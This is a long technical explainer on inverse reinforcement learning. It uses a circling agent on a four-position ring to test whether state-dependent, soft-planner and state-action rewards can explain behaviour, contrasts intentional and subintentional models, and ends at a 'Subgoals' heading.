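# Inverse reinforcement learning when the demonstrator may not be planning: intentional and subintentional models of behaviour

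## Reward functions, planning and the two kinds of behavioural model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent may be in, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Economists and psychologists similarly infer people's preferences from their choices, but according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), that work typically deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them. The observed agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, is called the demonstrator or the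 expert, even if it is bad at what it does.

*A Bayesian Approach to Policy Recognition and State Representation Learning* (Šošić, Zoubir and Koeppl, 2016) simulates a demonstrator that moves in circles on a flat plane. At each step the agent picks one of 24 compass directions and moves one unit that way, with a little random noise in where it lands. It sees only which of sixteen regions it is in, not its exact position. Each region has a best direction for keeping to the circle, and the agent picks at random between that direction and the two next to it. Outside a radius of 5 it travels the other way round. Šošić and colleagues describe the agent's "overall goal" as circling the origin as well as its actions allow, but the policy they wrote is closer to a lookup table that assigns each of the sixteen regions one of eight rules for choosing a direction.

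Saying that this agent circles because of a reward could mean that the agent works out, at each step, which direction will bring it the most reward. It could also mean only that an observer can find some reward for which circling is a good plan, or that such a reward is a convenient way of describing the motion. These readings are easy to confuse, and a few definitions help to keep them apart.

### States, rewards and values

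The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and a *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward may depend only on the current state (a *state-dependent* reward) or also on the action taken there (a *state-action reward*). A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

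The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. The *action value* is the same total for an agent that takes one particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the two like this, with π for the policy, R for the reward, T for the transition probability and the sums running over next states s′:

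V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

A ring of four positions is enough to see these at work. Call them North, East, South and West. The agent can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stay, and its moves never fail. Put a reward of 1 on North and nothing anywhere else, and set γ to 0.9. The best policy is to go to North and stay there, which earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. East and West are one step away, so each is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and South is worth 8.1. The action values under this best policy are:

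| State | Clockwise | Anticlockwise | Stay | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9.1 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |
| East | 7.29 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| South | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| West | 9 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 |

An agent that always steps clockwise passes North once every four steps. Starting from North, it earns 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + …, or about 2.9, whereas staying there would earn 10. A reward on North is therefore a poor explanation of circling. If every reward is zero, every policy earns nothing, so circling is optimal, but so is every other policy.

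### Inverting an assumed planner

A *planner* is a procedure that turns a reward function and a model of the environment into a policy. One simple planner picks the highest number in each row of the table. In AIhub's formal statement of IRL, the observer infers a reward function from a policy that the demonstrator computed from that reward. The observer must therefore assume a planner before inferring the reward, and assuming a different planner would lead to a different reward from the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the simplest assumption, that the behaviour is optimal. Three later methods, now the classical ones, relaxed this assumption in different ways.

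*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced maximum-margin IRL. The motivating example was highway driving, which Abbeel and Ng could do competently without being able to write down how they traded off speed, following distance and choice of lane. They assume that the demonstrator is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximise a weighted sum of features that the observer can measure but whose weights are unknown. The value of any policy then depends on its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted total of each feature. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is small. The result is a policy, possibly a random mixture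 of several, that does almost as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights were. However, a policy can match the demonstrator's performance while behaving differently. On the ring, suppose the features are the four positions and the agent starts at a random one. An agent that circles and an agent that never moves both have feature expectations of 2.5 for each position, so the second counts as a perfect imitation of the first.

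Many policies produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng offer no principle for choosing between them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrated totals and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. When actions have predictable outcomes, the probability of a path is then proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. When outcomes are random, the paper uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The assumed demonstrator therefore makes mistakes, but rarely ones that lose a lot of reward. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers covering over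 100,000 miles, treating each trip as an attempt to reach a destination by a high-reward route. Before fitting, they discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or "too cyclic", and the cyclic trips are presumably the kind that this planning model fits worst.

In their Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir model the demonstrator's mistakes as errors in choosing single actions. They explicitly assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward, so it does not explore at random, and that its policy does not change with time or with what happened earlier. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's value if the demonstrator behaves optimally afterwards, and α expresses the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. In the ring's East position, with the reward on North and α = 1, the demonstrator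 has a 63 per cent chance of stepping anticlockwise towards North, a 26 per cent chance of staying and an 11 per cent chance of stepping clockwise away from North. With α = 5, the chance of stepping anticlockwise is 99 per cent. The observer combines these probabilities with a prior over reward functions to get a distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir think the distribution is necessary because a typical record of behaviour is compatible with several quite different rewards.

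Both models are *soft planners*, meaning that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected return. Their predictions can still differ. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir use splits the probability at the first fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. The difference was modest on the taxi data, where the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.3 per cent under the action-based model.

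All three methods, as originally presented, put the reward on states. Ramachandran and Amir do this to avoid overfitting, since the data usually contain little information about the value of actions. Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that state-action features would add no difficulty. The choice matters a great deal for the circling agent. Šošić and colleagues argue that no simple state-dependent reward can explain its motion.

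### Models with goals and models without

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in "Intentional Systems" (1971) and later in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. One can calculate them from the computer's physics, or from its program on the assumption that it works as designed. One can also suppose that the computer wants to win and understands the position, and ask what a rational player would do. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance. It is useful because someone with no access to the circuits or the program can still make good guesses about the next move.

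Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) draw a similar division mathematically in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which presents a framework dating from 2005. They consider an agent that must plan while another agent acts in the same environment. In the standard tool for planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent keeps a probability distribution over states it cannot see directly, and other agents are represented only as noise in the transition model. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive POMDP*, the planner holds joint beliefs about the physical world and candidate models of the other agent. They sort these models into two classes. An *intentional model* ascribes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, while a *subintentional model* predicts its actions without doing so.

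Their running example is a game with two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1, and the player hears the growl from the wrong side 15 per cent of the time. A player who looks only one step ahead should open a door once they are 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. Starting from even odds, the player is 85 per cent sure after one growl, so they listen again. After a second growl from the same side, they are 97 per cent sure and open the opposite door. An intentional model uses this calculation to predict the player's next move, which requires assumptions about what the player has heard, what they want and how far ahead they look.

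The simplest subintentional model, the *no-information model*, gives every action the same probability. If the actions are opening the left door, opening the right door and listening, each has a probability of one third. In *fictitious play*, a slightly less simple model from game theory, the observer assumes that the other agent draws its actions from a fixed distribution, and estimates that distribution by counting how often each action occurs. A Dirichlet distribution represents the observer's initial uncertainty, which in practice means adding a small imaginary count to each action before the real counting starts.

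Suppose an agent on the ring makes one full clockwise circuit from North. The no-information model gives those four steps a probability of 1 in 81, or 1.2 per cent. Fictitious play, starting with an imaginary count of 1 for each of the three actions, gives them 1 in 15, and gives a second circuit 1 in 3. The soft planner with α = 1 and a reward on North gives the first circuit 0.7 per cent, which is lower than under the no-information model. Bayesian IRL would shift probability from that reward to others, including the all-zero reward, under which all action values are equal and the soft planner is identical to the no-information model.

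Fictitious play works here because the actions are recorded as "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". If the observer recorded compass headings instead, the circling agent would use each heading equally often, and the counts would not help predict its next move. Fictitious play also ignores where the agent is. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention finite-state controllers, which have a small memory, as a more powerful kind of subintentional model. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) also classes finite-state machines as subintentional, because they describe an agent without ascribing beliefs or rationality to it.

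In the interactive POMDP, every model of the other agent contains a function from that agent's history of observations to a distribution over its actions. An intentional model derives this function from beliefs and preferences, while a subintentional model specifies it directly. The two can have the same function in a given environment, in which case they make identical predictions there and no amount of further observation in that environment can distinguish them.

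The distinction then spread beyond game-like settings. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey methods for predicting properties of another agent, such as its actions, goals and beliefs. Šošić and colleagues apply the two labels to learning from demonstration, the field that builds models of a task from examples of someone doing it. Their main example of an intentional approach is IRL, and their example of a subintentional one is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded behaviour without modelling goals. The meaning of "intentional" has become looser. For Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, an intentional model needs beliefs as well as preferences, whereas classical IRL methods assume that the demonstrator knows what state it is in and explain its behaviour through the reward alone.

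Šošić and colleagues decline to say which kind of model is better in general. They note that intentional models have a reputation for generalising well, because an intention is a compact description of a task, but that the generalisation fails if the observer gets the intention wrong. There are usually many ways of doing a task and many rewards compatible with each way, so an intentional model also needs prior knowledge to choose among them. Inferring an intention may also be harder than necessary, for instance when one only wants to describe behaviour locally. They add cases where the assumption of near-optimal behaviour looks wrong from the start, such as a machine that has developed a fault, or an agent that triggers events at random to see how its surroundings respond. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude the second kind of agent, the explorer. Šošić and colleagues propose a method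 that infers a policy without a reward but also learns how the demonstrator divides up the state space, and they regard it as a hybrid of the two approaches.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a demonstrator acts for the sake of a reward may mean that it planned, that its behaviour is optimal for some reward, or that a reward is a useful summary of its behaviour. Any of these can be true without the others.

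To claim that the demonstrator planned is to claim that a process inside it compared possible courses of action by their consequences and chose one. We can tell from the simulated circling agent's program that it does not plan, because it only finds its region and draws a direction from a short list. An animal has no program to read, and its behaviour gives only indirect evidence of whether it plans.

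Whether a policy is optimal depends on the transition model and the reward, not on how the policy was produced. A printed card with the instructions "East: anticlockwise; South: clockwise; West: clockwise; North: stay" gives an optimal policy for the reward on North, although the card does no planning. An agent can also plan without being optimal. One of the agents on which Ramachandran and Amir tested their method maximised reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the problem called for, so it could miss the best policy even though it had a reward and looked ahead. The claim that a demonstrator is optimal has content only if the observer restricts which rewards are allowed, because, as Ziebart and colleagues observe, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstrated path optimal.

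A reward function is useful as a summary for practical reasons. Abbeel and Ng write that their whole field presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Saurabh Arora and Prashant Doshi give the standard reason, which is that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy unusable, while the learned reward still applies and a planner can compute a new policy from it. The reward doesn't have to be the demonstrator's own for this to work. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward, and an essay on the website Arbital, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, goes further and treats their "reward function" as a classifier that separates the demonstrator's behaviour from the attempts at imitation so far.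 Abbeel and Ng also cite work in biomechanics that accounts for the movement of primate limbs by supposing that the limb minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This can describe the limb's movement well whether or not anything in the animal calculates jerk.

The transfer argument has a limit, which depends on what the summary is for. If the aim is to build a machine that does the task, a reward that yields a sensible new policy after the environment changes is enough. If the aim is to predict the demonstrator, the reward helps only if the demonstrator plans, or at least adjusts to the change as a planner would. For example, if the ring is blocked between East and North, a planner that seeks North will go the long way round from East, but an agent following the printed card will keep trying to step anticlockwise.

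Ng and Russell proposed IRL both for learning skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The second use needs much stronger evidence than the first. Optimality is a sensible place to begin, because it is the only one of the three claims that an observer can check using only a policy, a transition model and a stated class of rewards.

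## Testing whether a state-dependent reward can explain the behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Their basic result covers finite problems in which the reward depends only on the state and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. The observer must know the transition model, the discount factor and the whole policy. A computer can then quickly find a reward that fits by solving a set of linear inequalities.

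### Ng and Russell's condition

Call the demonstrator's action a₁ in every state, whatever it actually is there. Write the unknown rewards as a column R, with one number per state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, writes out the theorem: the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

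(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the inequality must hold in every row.

The inverse matrix in the middle equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so each of its rows lists how often an agent that starts in one state and follows the policy will visit every state, with later visits discounted. On the ring of four positions with γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at North and always steps clockwise makes 2.91 discounted visits to North, 2.62 to East, 2.36 to South and 2.12 to West. Multiplying each count by that state's reward and adding the results gives the value of North under the policy, and the other rows give the values of the other states. The condition therefore reduces to P₁V ≥ PₐV, where V is the column of values under the demonstrator's policy. In every state, the expected next-state value of the demonstrator's action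 must be at least as high as that of any alternative.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, Oh shows that the current state's reward, R(s), drops out when actions are compared because it adds the same amount to the value of every action. A state-dependent reward can therefore favour an action only because of where the action leads.

With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in the unknown rewards, so they can serve as constraints in a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities. So does any other constant reward, because each row of P₁ and Pₐ sums to 1, which gives every action the same expected value. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell maximise the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the demonstrator's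 action and the best alternative, minus a penalty for large rewards. A cap on the size of each reward stops the gaps from growing without limit.

The test has three possible outcomes, which *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes geometrically. Each inequality corresponds to a point, and a reward that fits corresponds to a plane through the origin with all the points on one side or on the plane itself. If some plane has every point strictly on one side, there is a reward for which the demonstrator's action beats every alternative in every state. If every such plane passes through at least one point, a reward may still fit, but some alternative always ties with the demonstrator's action. In the third outcome, only constant rewards fit, and the policy fails the test completely. Komanduru and Honorio instead describe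 a regime in which no non-zero reward fits, which taken literally never happens, because constant rewards always fit.

### The ring

Suppose the demonstrator always steps clockwise, although it could also stay or step anticlockwise. A reward of 1 on North is already a poor explanation of circling, but it fails the test at only one position. Under the demonstrator's own policy, North is worth 2.91, West 2.62, South 2.36 and East 2.12. A clockwise step from East, South or West leads to a more valuable position. The test fails at North, where the step takes the agent from 2.91 to 2.12.

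Moving the reward to East just moves the problem to East. In fact no reward gets rid of it. For clockwise to be at least as good as staying, each position's value can be at most the value of the next one, so

V(North) ≤ V(East) ≤ V(South) ≤ V(West) ≤ V(North)

The chain ends where it began, so all four values are equal. The reward in each state is that state's value minus γ times the value of the next state, so only a constant reward fits. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including standing still.

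The argument doesn't use the anticlockwise action. It holds for any ring length and any discount factor, even if clockwise steps sometimes fail and leave the agent in place. Intuitively, an agent would stop at its favourite position, and would have no reason to move if it didn't have one. A reward for stepping clockwise would explain the behaviour, but that is a state-action reward.

If the agent can't stay and must go clockwise or anticlockwise, however, the inequalities require East and West to have equal values and North and South to have equal values, but the two pairs can differ. A reward of 1 on North and South and 0 on East and West then fits the behaviour. It still doesn't explain why the agent goes clockwise, because both directions are equally good in every state.

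Ties like this can break when the observer has to estimate the transition model from data. Suppose anticlockwise steps never fail, but the observer estimates that 2 per cent of those from North leave the agent at North. Values of 1 at West, 0.99 at East and 0 at North and South then satisfy every inequality, with clockwise strictly better at North and South. This apparent goal comes entirely from the estimation error. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that an observer would need infinitely many samples to settle such cases. They also show that, where a strict fit exists, the number of samples needed to find a valid reward grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and with the inverse square of the margin by which the best reward separates the policy from the alternatives.

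How the observer picks the reward matters too. Komanduru and Honorio propose choosing the smallest reward that satisfies every inequality by a fixed margin. They compared this with Ng and Russell's objective on 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and checked each reward against the true transition probabilities. Given enough samples, their method succeeded almost every time, far more often than Ng and Russell's.

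In the ring with the option to stay, by contrast, only constant rewards satisfy the inequalities even if the transition model has small errors, because the inequalities' coefficient vectors surround the origin.

### The same test for a soft planner

IRL also fails on the ring when we allow the planner to make mistakes, so the condition's demand for perfect optimality is not the only reason it fails.

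Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a soft planner that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a standard measure of their spread. The planner then chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ]

where both Q and V include future bonuses. Here λ does the job of 1/α in Bayesian IRL. Unlike the demonstrator in Bayesian IRL, this planner expects to go on choosing randomly in future, but the difference has no effect on what follows.

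The *log-odds* of clockwise over staying is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With a state-dependent reward, R(s) cancels as before, and on the ring

log-odds(s) = γ[V(next) − V(s)] / λ

Each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign around the ring, so the four log-odds sum to zero. With α = 1, the reward on North gives log-odds of −0.9 at North, −0.81 at East, +0.81 at South and +0.9 at West. If in one state this planner prefers moving clockwise to staying, then in at least one other state it must prefer staying. Raising α multiplies all four log-odds by the same factor, so their sum remains zero.

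No state-dependent reward can achieve a *log loss* below ln 3, or about 1.10. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the action the demonstrator took, so lower is better. Over complete circuits, rotating a set of values around the ring doesn't change the log loss, because the demonstrator behaves identically at every position. The log-likelihood is also a concave function of the values, so averaging several sets of values gives a fit at least as good as the average of their fits. Averaging any set of values with its three other rotations therefore cannot make the fit worse. The resulting average has the same value at every position, which gives each action a probability of 1/3 and a log loss of ln 3. The reward on North has a higher log loss, about 1.26.

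A table that counts the actions taken in each state has no such lower limit on its log loss. If every action starts with an imaginary count of 1, the table gives all three actions equal probability on the first circuit, so its log loss is also ln 3. On the second circuit it gives clockwise a probability of 1/2, for a log loss of 0.69. The log loss falls to 0.18 by the tenth circuit and 0.02 by the hundredth, and it continues towards zero.

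Cao and colleagues give the exact test for any finite problem, using one action as a reference. Some state-dependent reward explains the policy if and only if there is a set of state values such that, for every state and every other action, the log-odds of that action over the reference equal the discounted difference in expected next-state value, divided by λ. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator gives every action some probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to an agent that always goes clockwise, but it does apply to one that goes clockwise 98 per cent of the time and takes each of the other actions 1 per cent. That agent's log-odds are 4.6 at every position and sum to about 18, whereas a state-dependent reward requires them to sum to zero.

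These equations are much harder to satisfy than Ng and Russell's inequalities. A soft policy on the ring has eight free numbers, two for each position. A state-dependent reward has four, but effectively only three, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. In general, with n states and k actions, the policy has n(k − 1) free numbers and the reward has only n − 1, so even with two actions the reward has one too few. A soft policy picked at random will almost certainly fail the test in any environment. By contrast, Cao and colleagues show that a state-action reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability.

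For a soft planner, then, an inexact fit is normal and not very informative. Real data would produce one anyway, because action frequencies in a finite sample never match the true probabilities exactly. The size of the misfit is more informative. Cao and colleagues suggest that when the equations have no solution, one could take the least-squares solution, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible. An observer can also compare log losses, as above. On the ring, the gap between 1.10 and almost zero is as large as it could be, because the best soft planner does no better than guessing.

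### Why the test fails, and what the record looks like

The demonstrator's behaviour when it revisits a state is the most useful thing to examine after a failure.

If the demonstrator does the same thing each time it visits a state, apart from occasional slips, it has a stable state policy, and the likely problem is that no state-dependent reward favours that policy. This happens in the ring example, where the table of actions predicts the demonstrator well and every planner with a state-dependent reward predicts it badly. The observer should also check the transition model before attributing the problem to the reward. For example, if the demonstrator on the ring has no brakes and cannot reverse, clockwise is its only real option, and no reward is needed to explain its behaviour. In their earlier paper on policy recognition, Šošić and colleagues warn that even small errors in the assumed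 dynamics can accumulate in planning-based methods and give consistently wrong policies.

If the demonstrator does different things in the same state, its reward may have changed, or its decisions may depend on something that the observer's description of the state leaves out. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, see these as the only two plausible explanations when a rational agent appears to change its policy over time. They assume that the transition probabilities stay constant and that the agent knows its environment completely. Under those assumptions, decision theory guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the state.

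This test helps narrow down the explanations, but it is a little too strict. The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy depends only on the state, not that all of them do, and an agent that is indifferent between two actions can alternate between them without losing reward. The theorem also assumes that the task has no deadline. In the finite-horizon problems that Cao and colleagues analyse, the planner's policy depends on the time step even when the reward is fixed, because an action that takes ten steps to produce a reward is worthless with five steps left. One can treat the remaining time as a missing part of the state, so that the second explanation covers deadlines, but to an observer who hasn't thought of this, the agent will seem to change its mind. The argument doesn't apply to agents that are still learning or aren't rational.

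Three demonstrators on the ring are each observed for 1,000 steps. Ann alternates between one clockwise lap and one anticlockwise lap. Ben flips a coin before every step to decide the direction. Cal goes clockwise for 500 steps, then anticlockwise for the other 500. All three go each way about half the time from every position, and none of them ever stays. For each demonstrator, a table of actions by position reaches a log loss of about ln 2, or 0.69. By the symmetry argument above, the best soft planner with a state-dependent reward gets about 1.10.

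The order of the actions distinguishes Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann's next step depends on her previous one, since she reverses at North and carries on elsewhere. A table that includes the previous action will soon predict her perfectly, but it doesn't help predict Ben. It also predicts Cal at all but one step, so this check alone can't tell Ann from Cal. Splitting the record in half can, because Cal's behaviour differs between the halves while Ann's stays the same.

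Ann's behaviour depends on the past. So does the behaviour of a guard who walks up and down a corridor, because the guard's direction in the middle depends on which end they visited last. Context that the observer cannot see produces similar data, except that the recorded past may not predict the choice. Šošić and colleagues give two ways this can happen. The demonstrator may have information that the observer lacks, or its strategy may depend on something that the observer deliberately left out of the state because the demonstrator's actions don't affect it, such as a plan chosen before the start. The observer can test whether a recorded variable matters by adding it to the table and checking whether predictions on new data improve. If no recorded variable helps, the observer can't tell the missing context from randomness.

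A change of goal typically appears as a long stretch of behaviour that fits one policy followed by a long stretch that fits another. If each stretch passes the reward test on its own, as it would for someone who heads for North all morning and for South all afternoon, a change of goal is a natural explanation. Cal's aims could also have changed, but both halves of the record fail the test, so splitting it improves the predictions without revealing a state-dependent goal. Isolated deviations are harder to interpret. Šošić and colleagues point out that if the agent's aims are fixed, a different action at a revisited state can only be a mistake, but if aims can change, it may be the first sign of a new one. They argue that telling these apart requires the timing of the actions, and that without it, it is easy to confuse noise with a change of intention.

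Changing aims and memory are not sharply distinct. An agent whose aim switches whenever it reaches a landmark remembers which landmark comes next, and both descriptions give the same predictions. Cal reversed only once, and the record does not show whether a new goal, a timer or a rule about the number of circuits caused the reversal.

Ben is deliberately random. The policy-recognition paper mentions environments with several agents, where an optimal deterministic policy often doesn't exist. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a predictable player loses. In the data, deliberate randomness appears as stable action frequencies, and neither the past nor any other recorded variable helps predict the actions more accurately. A classical planner cannot account for this, because in a Markov decision process randomising never earns more than the best of the actions being mixed. At most, the reward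 can make the actions tie. A soft planner does randomise, but its values determine how often it takes each action. Ben goes both ways equally often and never stays, whereas under any state-dependent reward a soft planner has at least one position where it is at least as likely to stay as to go one of the two ways.

Unlike the other cases, faults and fraud have no characteristic pattern. Šošić and colleagues note that faulty behaviour can be arbitrarily far from optimal, in which case no simple reward can explain it. But a cleaning robot with a jammed wheel may circle as reliably as the demonstrator on the ring, and a loose connection may produce actions as random as Ben's. A fraudster may be planning very competently, but not for the account holder's benefit. Identifying these cases requires a comparison with normal behaviour. Šošić and colleagues describe the task as detecting when an agent's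 policy departs from its known nominal one, which requires an earlier record or a specification. An observer who has only the faulty behaviour can learn that the reward model fits badly, but not that something has broken.

### What the expressivity theorems cover

Several theorems show that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, but they concern a different question from the ring result and don't generalise it. A *Markov reward* here can't depend on history, but it can depend on the action and the next state as well as the current state. Rewarding each clockwise step therefore makes clockwise the only optimal behaviour on the ring. In the same way, a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy the only optimal one, apart from what the policy would do in states it never reaches.

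In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study whether someone can use a reward to communicate a task to a learning agent. The environments are finite, with a fixed discount factor and starting state. A task can be a set of acceptable deterministic policies, a partial ordering of such policies from better to worse, or a partial ordering of state-action sequences of a fixed length. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if, from the starting state, they all have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses an ordering if the policies' values or the sequences' discounted returns follow that order. Abel and colleagues prove that for each of these three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

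One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes only those four optimal. Suppose that on the ring, "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" are the only acceptable policies. If both are optimal, then both directions are optimal at every position, so an agent that moves back and forth between North and East is also optimal. Because a Markov reward determines the optimal actions in each state separately, it can't limit the optimal policies to those that choose the same direction in every state.

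In another, less interesting example, an agent never reaches a certain state, so no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this case and notes more generally that Abel and colleagues define both the preferences and the reward on the environment's own state space. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a reward defined on a richer state, such as one that includes the direction of the first step.

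Abel and colleagues also show how to decide in polynomial time whether a reward exists for a given task, and how to construct one if it does. Their method for acceptable policies resembles Ng and Russell's. It computes the discounted state visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action, then uses a linear programme to look for a reward that separates the two groups. They tried this on random sets of policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets rose as the policies in a set became less alike. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

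When several environments share states and actions, a reward may be able to express a task in each of them separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. So even if a demonstrator is consistent, there may be no one reward that reproduces its behaviour in every environment.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to express a set of acceptable policies. It also shows that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some reward made up of several numbers instead of one. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study objectives that combine several rewards, objectives that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" objectives, which concern what could happen as well as what does. For each family, they derive the exact conditions under which a single Markov reward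 can express an objective, and they find that most objectives in the family don't meet them.

For IRL, the theorems matter most when the data cover more than one policy. If an observer pools records from people who each walk steadily in their own direction, any Markov reward that makes all of them optimal also makes zigzagging optimal. With one demonstrator and one deterministic policy, some Markov reward that depends on actions will always fit, even if no Markov reward expresses the demonstrator's real objective. For example, a cautious driver may care about the worst case, and an observer could still find a reward that makes the driver's usual route optimal. But that reward may rank the rejected routes quite differently from how the driver would.

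## Keeping the planner and enriching the reward

When no state-dependent reward fits, an observer can always make the model fit by letting the reward depend on the action. Without further restriction, though, such a reward can fit any behaviour, so the fit is uninformative. Several groups of researchers have kept the planner and looked for a reward that is more flexible than one number per state but cannot fit every possible record.

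### A reward that copies the policy

Any deterministic policy is the only optimal policy under a reward of 1 for the action it picks in each state and 0 for every other action, because it earns the maximum at every step and each deviation earns 1 less. For a policy that always steps clockwise on the four-position ring with γ = 0.9, stepping clockwise is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in every position, while staying or stepping anticlockwise is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. This construction uses only the demonstrator's policy, so it works just as well for a cleaning robot with a jammed wheel.

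A soft planner with an entropy bonus weighted by λ can reproduce any demonstrator's policy π that gives every action some probability, if the reward for each action is λ log π(a | s). If every state has a value of zero, each action's value Q is just its reward, and the planner takes the action with probability exp(Q/λ) = π(a | s), as the demonstrator does. The state values are zero because this planner values a state at λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), which equals λ log 1 = 0 when the probabilities sum to 1. With λ = 1, an agent that goes clockwise 98 per cent of the time and takes each other action 1 per cent of the time gets a reward of −0.02 for clockwise and −4.61 for each of the others.

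The planner in Bayesian IRL expects to choose the best action in the future, so its reward needs a correction. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) calculate the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the best action in the next state from the log-probability of each action. This calculation is one part of their method for demonstrators with several intentions.

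A good fit is evidence for a model only if the fit could have been bad. Here a good fit was guaranteed, because the observer computes the reward from the policy and the planner then computes the same policy from that reward. Saying that the agent gets a reward for stepping clockwise therefore adds nothing to saying that it steps clockwise.

The reward also contains numbers that the behaviour does not determine. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, n more than the policy has free numbers. An observer can pick any value V(s) for each state and use the reward

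r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

and the soft planner's policy stays the same. Suppose V is 5 at North and 0 elsewhere. For the agent that goes clockwise 98 per cent of the time, a clockwise step from North now pays 4.98, while a clockwise step from West, which brings it to North, pays −4.52. The agent appears to hate arriving at North and love leaving it, but it circles exactly as before. The choice between these rewards affects predictions only if something about the environment changes.

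State-action rewards become informative once the observer restricts them. If a clockwise step must have the same reward in every position, a single reward value is enough to explain circling, and the model could not fit an agent that turned back at South.

### Subgoals

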